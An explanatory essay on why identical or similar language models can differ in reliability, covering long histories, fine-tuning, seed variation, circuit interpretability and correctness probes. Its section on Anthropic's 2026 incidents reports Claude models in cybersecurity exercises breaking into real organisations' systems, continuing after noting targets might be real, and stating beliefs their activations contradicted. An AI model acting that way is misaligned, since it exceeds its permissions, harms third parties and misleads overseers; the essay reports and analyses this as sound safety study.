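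The harm done by a long history alone is less clear. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) reports that when all of a user's past conversations were in the prompt, accuracy on questions about them fell from 82% to about 65% as the history grew to 300 conversations. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), scores on factual questions also fell as the software retrieved more of the user's history. But in *BioMem* (2026), a medical test, models stayed accurate when given the full history of up to 238 sessions. One memory system's accuracy in that test fell from about 95% on the shortest histories to 74% on the longest, though the researchers caution that the long histories came with different questions, which may have been harder.

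Developers can also train the model further on a person's history (fine-tuning), which changes its weights. A fine-tuned copy may answer differently even when its prompt contains no history, and deleting the stored conversations won't undo the training. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compares fine-tuning with adding history to the prompt, using the same histories of 50 invented users. In one version, researchers trained a small set of extra weights for each user. In the other, software retrieved passages from the user's history and added them to the prompt. The trained version was 47 percentage points better at matching how the user would behave, and the retrieval version was 90 points better at declining to answer when the history didn't contain the answer. The retrieval version's prompt also included a standing instruction about when to decline, which may explain some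 of the second gap.

Further training can also bring a model's general knowledge up to date. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six small models on newer web pages and tested them on questions about still later events, written using the method of Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns daily news into questions. Five of the six models improved, but the average gain was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital has reason to repeat its 500 test cases after an update like this, and also after switching on a memory feature, even though the feature leaves the weights file unchanged.

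### The new evil demon problem

In all the cases so far, the model's input or the questions changed. Philosophers have also considered a case in which everything inside a thinker stays the same and only the outside world differs.

Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceives him about everything he seems to see. In *Justification and Truth* (1984), Stewart Cohen used a victim of such a demon to argue against reliabilism. The victim has exactly the same experiences as we do and reasons from them in the same way, but almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false. When she seems to see a tree, she appears to have as good a reason as we would to believe that one is in front of her. Yet her way of forming beliefs nearly always leads to false ones, so a simple version of reliabilism implies that we are justified and she isn't. This is known as the new evil demon problem. It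 differs from Twin Earth, which raised doubts about what a person's words refer to.

A faulty laboratory machine could have the same role for a medical model as the demon. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a summariser, and each copy always reports the potassium level in the notes correctly. The notes are accurate at the first hospital, but at the second, the potassium machine gives a wrong result for 30% of patients. Both copies are right every time if a summary only has to match the notes. If it has to be true of the patient, the first copy is still right every time, but the second is right only 70% of the time.

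We can also pick two patients, one from each hospital, whose notes match word for word, although only one of them has low potassium. On the same execution stack, the two copies will go through the same activations and give the same probability to "Potassium is low". Nobody could discover which patient the sentence is true of by inspecting the models, however good their tools were.

Reliabilists have offered several replies to Cohen. In his 1986 book, Goldman proposed judging a process by how reliable it is in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. The victim's beliefs are then justified because her eyesight and reasoning would work well in such a world. A supplier does something similar when it says its model is 99% accurate on correctly recorded notes. That may describe the model fairly, but a hospital with a faulty machine would be unwise to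 expect 99%. Other philosophers hold that the victim's beliefs are unjustified but she is blameless for holding them.

Whichever reply is right, the example distinguishes how well a system responds to its input from how often it is right. This distinction helps engineers identify what to repair when something goes wrong, which at the second hospital is the machine and not the model.

### Anthropic's 2026 incidents

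In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its models or their surroundings had caused a failure. It had been testing Claude models in security exercises where the task was to break into fictional targets. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the models had mostly acted under a "false belief" that what they found was part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or conduct, though it added that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone further than it should have whatever it believed. On the July account, the models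 resembled the demon's victim because their actions would have been acceptable in a simulation and somebody else's mistake had made them harmful.

After further investigation, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August 2026 that the models may have interpreted the evidence so as to keep their original belief. In September, it published a fuller assessment, which concluded that the July account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless.

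In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from outside systems during its incident, one response at a time. The copies judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original model. A second model gives a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run working out whether the internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy read 66% of the same evidence that way.

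Other experiments tested whether the belief affected Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic reran the model from a point in the incident and added stronger signs that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. When told unmistakably that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A false belief may therefore explain part of its behaviour, but the model also carried on in many runs where it had written that the target might be real.

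According to both the July and September accounts, a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It was mistaken about what it had permission to do because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned that assumption.

The incidents are therefore not a clean case of identical internal states in different worlds. Cohen's victim has exactly the same experiences as we do, so she has no evidence of the difference. The Claude models, however, received responses from real systems, which differed from what a sealed exercise would have given them. Different inputs produce different activations, and the models could have used the difference to work out where they were, as the copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence in isolation mostly did.

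Mythos 5 also may not have been in the state of mind its words suggested. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text produced a description of the environment as real. The tools' output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The comparison between the original model and its copies fits better with the experiments on long conversations. The weights and the individual pieces of evidence were the same, but the original model's prompt also contained a long record of its own earlier actions. Anthropic found a similar effect when it reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in the prompt, and 40% of the time if three more of its own turns followed the reminder.

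Anthropic later built simulated exercises to see whether newer models would do the same. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A model would act the same way in a simulation as in the real world if it received exactly the same inputs, but no simulation reproduces those inputs exactly. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about predicting from this what they would do on the real internet.

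## How much a partial description of the internals settles

Buyers often learn that two models have the same architecture, or that researchers have found the same circuit in both, and want to know whether the second model will be right as often as the first. They seldom compare two models with identical weights.

### One architecture, many models

Even when developers fix the architecture, the data and the training procedure, a model's final weights still depend on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's tests but behave differently elsewhere.

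In the best-known example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

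McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs that a model can't judge just by checking for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%. The copies agreed fairly well on most other parts of the unfamiliar test.

The copies' weights did reflect the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by whether one copy's weights could be changed gradually into another's without a large rise in error along the way. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting by scores on the difficult sentences.

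Recent experiments on larger models have found much smaller differences in average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tests for three training runs of a model with three billion weights. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which also used three seeds, reports standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion weights and 0.03 to 0.09 for models with 3.33 billion. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 runs of smaller models and also found training mostly consistent, apart from a few outlier runs.

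Runs with similar average scores can differ more on narrow tests. The three runs that scored within half a point of each other overall were 1.6 points apart on a grammar test. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. The gap between the best and worst seed was usually small, but in a tenth of the cases it was at least eight times the median gap.

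Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' next-token probabilities instead of their test scores. Late in training, larger models with different seeds became more alike again after diverging earlier, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed less on rare tokens than on common ones, and less on content words than on words such as "the". Drug names are usually rare content words, so a medical summariser's seed might matter most for words that are important to doctors.

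Fine-tuning seems less predictable than pre-training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the results on 1,000 questions. Scores varied between training runs roughly twice as much as the margin of error from the choice of questions alone, which is about 3.4 points either way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found large variation on many language tasks but hardly any on others. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a given human-like bias in judgement was almost absent with some seeds and much stronger with others, although scores on a general knowledge test varied less.

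A supplier that retrains its summariser with a new seed can therefore expect a similar average on familiar notes, but it has less reason to expect similar results on unusual ones. All of these experiments used models far smaller than Rio, which has 397 billion weights, and training a model of that size 50 times would be extremely expensive.

### Many explanations of one small network

Knowing a circuit is more informative than knowing the architecture, because the circuit depends on what the model has learned. But a network can contain several circuits that would each do the same job, and someone who finds one may wrongly assume it is the only one.

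Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of what a network does. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets those standards. They trained a network small enough that they could list its possible circuits. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

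The researchers tested each possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, but if she sets the threshold at 1.5, she will conclude that it computes AND. Her choice limits how she can interpret the neurons in the next layer, but may still leave several options.

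Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one checks for "A or B, but not both", and another checks for "A without B, or B without A". They chose two candidates and searched for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing those values and checking that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

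The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Preferring simpler explanations didn't resolve the ambiguity. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

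For XOR, the choice of explanation doesn't affect reliability. There are only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, and every explanation gives the right output for all four. Language models, however, receive inputs that nobody has tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations can fit the observed data equally well yet make completely different predictions about new data. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

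### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can list those in a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example).

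Yavuz next tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. A diagram that showed only one of them would be accurate but misleading about which neurons the model needs. The groups had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily researchers can misread what a group of neurons does. Switching off 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons therefore seemed to carry information about capitals, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same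 activations for every country, so they probably supplied something the model needed for all the questions.

Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D" and then "A B C", the model should produce "D". Circuits extracted using common tokens had different connections from those extracted using rare ones, yet circuits found with one kind of token generally worked with other kinds too. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

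In this case, the alternative circuits seem to describe the same process, which makes the ambiguity less worrying. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in how to carry out the analysis and found the opposite, that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results may be right about the circuits studied, so researchers who find two circuits for one task need to test whether the circuits behave alike.

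The circuit that researchers find can also depend on how the inputs are worded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that two small models used different circuits for the same grammatical task when the sentences followed different templates. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found with one version of a task often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another version. A supplier that claims to have found "the circuit" for reading drug doses may have found only the one its model uses for the phrasings the supplier tried.

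Better methods can make the search for circuits more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran one such method on image classifiers with 40 different seeds, and the circuits from two runs overlapped by 97.3% on average. The choice of seed therefore made little difference, but this doesn't rule out other circuits that would work equally well, because a method can pick the same circuit every time even when others exist.

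### Is there one true explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained model contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to recover. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the model's internal steps. They argue that behaviour alone isn't enough because there are too many possible inputs to cover one by one.

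The argument for uniqueness is based on a well-known defence of scientific theories. If physics were badly wrong about the world, its accurate predictions would be a miracle. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of altering them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be far from the truth.

The XOR network is a difficult case for this argument. The 159 matches perfectly predicted the effects of altering the activations, but they included two different algorithms. The number of explanations in the toy networks also grew with size. Larger models may still leave less room for such coincidences because they have to handle far more varied inputs, but someone would have to show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers who want to recover the one true algorithm need evidence that distinguishes it from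 its rivals. This holds even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right.

### A shared circuit that covers 99.9% of inputs

Suppose two summarisers have different weights but share a circuit that copies drug doses from patients' notes. In both models, this circuit alone determines the dose in the summary for 99.9% of notes. The other 0.1% give the dose in an unusual unit, and for these notes other parts of each network also affect the result. The first model gets these doses right and the second gets them all wrong. A researcher who examines only the circuit will find no difference between the models.

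If the hospital tests both models on 1,000 randomly chosen notes, the probability that none of them contains the unusual unit is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

The test therefore misses the difference about 37% of the time. With the 500 cases the hospital planned to use, it would miss it 61% of the time. The hospital would need about 3,000 notes for a 95% chance of including at least one with the unusual unit.

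Let $u$ be the share of notes on which the shared circuit doesn't determine the output. The models' reliabilities can differ by at most $u$, by the same reasoning as for identical copies with different histories. Here $u$ is 0.001, and the reliabilities differ by a tenth of a percentage point. At 20 summaries a day, the second model would still report about seven wrong doses a year. The value of $u$ depends on the notes as well as the models. If the hospital opened a ward where 30% of notes used the unusual unit, the gap on that ward's notes would be 30 percentage points, without any change to either model's file.

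The bound holds only if the circuit determines the output on the inputs it is supposed to cover, and a careless test can overstate how well it does so. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit. One keeps only the connections that belong to the circuit. The other, which is common, keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, and it raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

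A partial description is much more useful if it includes its limits. If the supplier had told the hospital that the circuit didn't cover unusual units, the hospital could have checked a single note with such units and found the second model's error immediately.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the evidence so far concerns what partial descriptions fail to settle. Some of the best evidence that such descriptions can be informative comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted both a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. Both rules accept "(())", but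 only the counting rule accepts "))((".

The training data contained no strings on which the counting rule and the nesting rule disagree, so a model could learn either rule and do equally well. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. When tested on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule does. Another 18 went by the first bracket. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data shifted a model's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

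Li and colleagues then examined each model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. Some models had an attention head that picked out positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Any such position breaks the nesting rule, so the researchers guessed that models with such a head would follow that rule.

The guess was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The method found only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings, because the others had no head that met the researchers' definition. The number of layers was also informative, since none of the 90 single-layer models learned the nesting rule.

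The researchers also tested whether the attention heads could predict the behaviour of models they had set aside. Predictions based on the heads had an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the number of layers, the number of heads and one training setting scored 0.95. But when the new models combined depth and training setting in a way the researchers hadn't used to make the predictions, the score for layers, head count and training setting fell to 0.54, while the attention heads still scored 0.73.

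Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 models that turned statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but one that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't". Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences helped predict which rule a model would use on sentences like this one, with an AUROC of 0.76.

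Heads that predict a rule do not always carry it out. To test whether they do, the researchers flattened the attention in the bracket models so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected if those heads carry out the rule. Models with another type followed it more closely, so those heads had been working against the rule they predicted. In the question models, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns made almost no difference.

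A sign can therefore be useful even if researchers are wrong about what it does. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response without thinking that the hair causes it.

The same experiment shows that ablation can mislead when a model is tested only on familiar inputs. Flattening the attention reduced the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A hospital that switched off part of its summariser and tested the model on ordinary notes might conclude that the part was unimportant, even if the model needed that part for rare cases.

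This method would be hard to apply to a real medical model. Li and colleagues knew the two main rules in advance, and they could train hundreds of models and test each one on the unfamiliar strings. The hospital has two files, and nobody has listed the rules a summariser might have learned. The researchers expect larger models to be more difficult, partly because a single attention head probably matters less in a larger model.

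### Supporting a claim about untested inputs

One way a supplier could use a partial description to support a claim about untested notes is to show that the described circuit determines the output across a stated range of notes that includes them. The supplier would need to show that the rest of the network can't change the output, which is also a central difficulty in proving a model's accuracy from its weights.

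The hospital could instead rely on a correlation, as Li and colleagues did. It then wouldn't need the right account of the mechanism, but it would need a group of similar models that someone had already tested on the relevant kind of notes. It would also need a reason to think that its own model belongs in that group. A model trained on different data or at a much larger scale might not belong.

Researchers should look for rival explanations and try to rule them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation the evidence leaves open, with the uncertainty about each, and checking that the same method doesn't find equally good explanations in a network with random weights. When several circuits would each be enough to explain the model's behavior, it mainly recommends using a wider range of interventions.

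Ordinary inputs can sometimes also show which of two explanations is right. One researcher might think that the dose circuit copies the first number after the drug's name, and another that it copies the number next to "mg". Both explanations fit a note that reads "warfarin 5 mg", and more notes like it wouldn't help to decide between them. A note that reads "warfarin, 2 tablets, 5 mg in total" would, because the first explanation predicts a dose of 2 and the second a dose of 5.

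## Reading the correctness of an answer from activations

Finding circuits and attention heads takes a lot of work, and a doctor reading a model's summary mostly wants to know whether it is right. Researchers have tried to answer that question more directly with correctness probes, which use a model's activations to score how likely an answer is to be correct. Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

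### How to build a correctness probe

Researchers first collect answers and label each one right or wrong by checking it against an outside source, such as a database. They then fit the probe to the model's activations at a chosen layer and token, and test it on questions they didn't use for fitting.

In an influential early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They turned tables of facts into true statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. With some general science statements added, they had 6,084 sentences on six topics. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It labelled 71% of statements correctly for one model and 83% for another,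 where guessing would give 50%. Asking the first model directly whether a statement was true did little better than guessing.

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model's activations to register falsehood because text that follows a false statement often corrects it, so registering the falsehood would help the model predict the next token. They also explained how a model could produce a sentence and then register it as false. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", for example, it can't delete those words, and there are few truthful ways to finish the sentence.

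Facts about the world enter this procedure only through the labels. After fitting, the probe is a fixed function of the activations. A model that reads "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana" computes the same activations in 2018 and 2020 if it runs on the same hardware and software. The probe therefore gives the same score in both years, although the statement was true in 2018 but false in 2020.

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, measured how much outside labels improve a probe's accuracy. They had a Llama model check statements step by step and give its confidence in each. Using the same activations, they fitted one probe to the model's confidence and another to the true labels. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the two probes were almost equally accurate, at 90.4% and 91.3%. The true labels helped more on harder material,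 raising accuracy from 70.6% to 76.7% on ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions and from 68.4% to 77.8% on passages that models had written to continue Wikipedia articles.

### AUROC

Most researchers report a probe's AUROC. Here it is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score $s$ than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

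Suppose a probe scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give an AUROC of 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the same probe scored the correct answers 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, and the wrong ones 0.97 and 0.95, its AUROC would still be 0.83. A doctor who read those scores as probabilities would trust both wrong answers.

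### Right and wrong answers from one association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about Barack Obama to show how one association can produce both a true and a false answer. His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model might complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. (Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "worked" would make a better example than "studied".) The same association could lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. In both cases the model retrieves what it has stored about Obama and produces a city strongly linked to him.

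Their other example is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has stored nothing about this person may still guess "Portland". Both kinds of error are usually called hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

To study the difference, Cheang and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 factual queries asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They took the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database.

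The researchers used a causal intervention to sort the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about that person, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. The Llama model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

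In the later layers of the Llama model, the activations for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped heavily with those for correct answers. The researchers then tested five ways of detecting errors. The table gives the AUROC of each for the Llama model.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
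| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

On Mistral, the scores were 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.46 to 0.63 for associated ones. Page views, in the last row of the table, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though they don't involve the model. Much of what the probes picked up may have been whether the person was well known.

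At one cut-off, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. If a hospital used a detector with the rates for associated errors on 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contained an error, it would flag about 30 of the bad summaries and 305 of the good ones, so doctors would probably soon ignore it.

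Training a model to decline such questions had the same problem. The researchers trained the Llama model to decline questions on which it would have made an unassociated error, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but when they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

The study tested only two models, both small by current standards, and only prompts that asked for a single name or date. The researchers identified associated errors by blocking attention to the name, so it isn't surprising that attention to the name mattered for these errors. They acknowledge this, and also altered the activations at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used to sort the errors. Associated errors again resembled correct answers. The boundary between the categories is somewhat arbitrary because it is the average for correct answers, so some correct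 answers must fall below it.

Associated errors were also less common than unassociated ones, even for famous people. For the people with the most page views, the Llama model was right 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. About seven in ten of its errors about them were therefore unassociated, the kind that probes detect well. Cheang and colleagues are still right to worry about associated errors, because people probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones.

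### What the recall process can reveal

These results support a more general argument. If a model produces a true answer and a false answer by the same recall process, a probe that reads only that process can't separate them. In its strictest form, the argument is a simple piece of mathematics. Let $a$ stand for the activations and $g$ for any probe that turns them into a score. Then

$$p(a \mid \text{correct}) = p(a \mid \text{wrong}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{AUROC}(g) = 0.5 \text{ for every } g$$

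If correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of activations, no probe can do better than guessing, however complex it is and however much data it is trained on.

The two hospitals with matching notes and different patients fit this description exactly, but the Obama and Chicago example doesn't, because "born" and "worked" are different words and produce different activations. A probe fitted on thousands of labelled birthplaces might learn to flag answers that name the city where a politician made a career, though it would then be using a regularity that the researchers had supplied through the labels. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors also suggests that the activations differed slightly, so the experiment doesn't show that these errors are undetectable. It does give good reason to think that strong recall is a poor sign of truth, and that a detector that mainly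 measures recall will miss many errors.

Guesses about unknown names are different because the model's internal process changes. The Llama model's activations at the name were weaker, less information passed from the name to the end of the prompt, and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. A probe can detect these changes without any information about where Brenda Johnston was born.

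Probes can also find errors in longer answers from larger models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that a probe detected hallucinated entities, such as made-up names, in long texts by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.87. A method based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.71. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the model raised the probe's score to 0.90. Probes fitted on short answers did worse on long ones, so a hospital would want a probe fitted on text as long as its own summaries.

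Some of the information that probes use isn't specific to the answering model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model's activations on a question could be used to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. For mathematics, this worked as well as using the answering model's own activations, and for facts it worked about as well for two of the three models tested. One reason is that the same questions tended to be hard for all the models. Any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

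The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. Probes seem to detect something about what a particular model has stored, but a good overall score may depend more on how hard the questions are.

### New wordings and new subjects

A hospital would need a probe to work on its own notes, which rarely read like a textbook. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well probes handle changes in writing style, using 500 medical exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used a language model to rewrite every question and answer in four ways: as a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post would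 phrase it. They fitted probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

On new textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. It fell by only 0.03 when the researchers tested the probes on medical specialties left out of the fitting, and by about 0.10 on the other three styles. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Fitting the probes on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the loss.

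Switching to different exam questions lowered AUROC more, by 0.12 on one set and by 0.21 on another. On the second set it was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to guessing. The researchers rewrote 100 questions from the harder set in the format of the original exam, but this didn't help. By elimination, they suspect that the drop came from how the examiners wrote the wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned to recognise the original exam's typical wrong answers.

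The probabilities the probes gave were also badly calibrated, differing from the actual share of correct answers by about 34 percentage points on average. For the two larger models, asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but did worse when the statements contained typos, unusual word order or negation, or were translated into French or Spanish. The researchers fitted new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't just due to using the original probes on unfamiliar text. It occurred even on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Mishra and colleagues think this brittleness occurs with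 some alterations but not with broad changes of style.

Other tests have had more encouraging results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on some topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between tests of factual recall but generally failed on new kinds of task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the others.

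### Contradicting information and having wrong information

Suppose the hospital's summariser writes that a patient's potassium is normal when it is low. A probe could catch this error if the notes said "low" and the model's activations registered it, because the summary would then contradict information in the activations. It could not catch the error if the notes themselves were wrong, as at the hospital with the faulty potassium machine.

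Models sometimes give answers that conflict with their own activations. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a probe with an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.650, and the models' own yes-or-no replies were about as poor, at 0.665.

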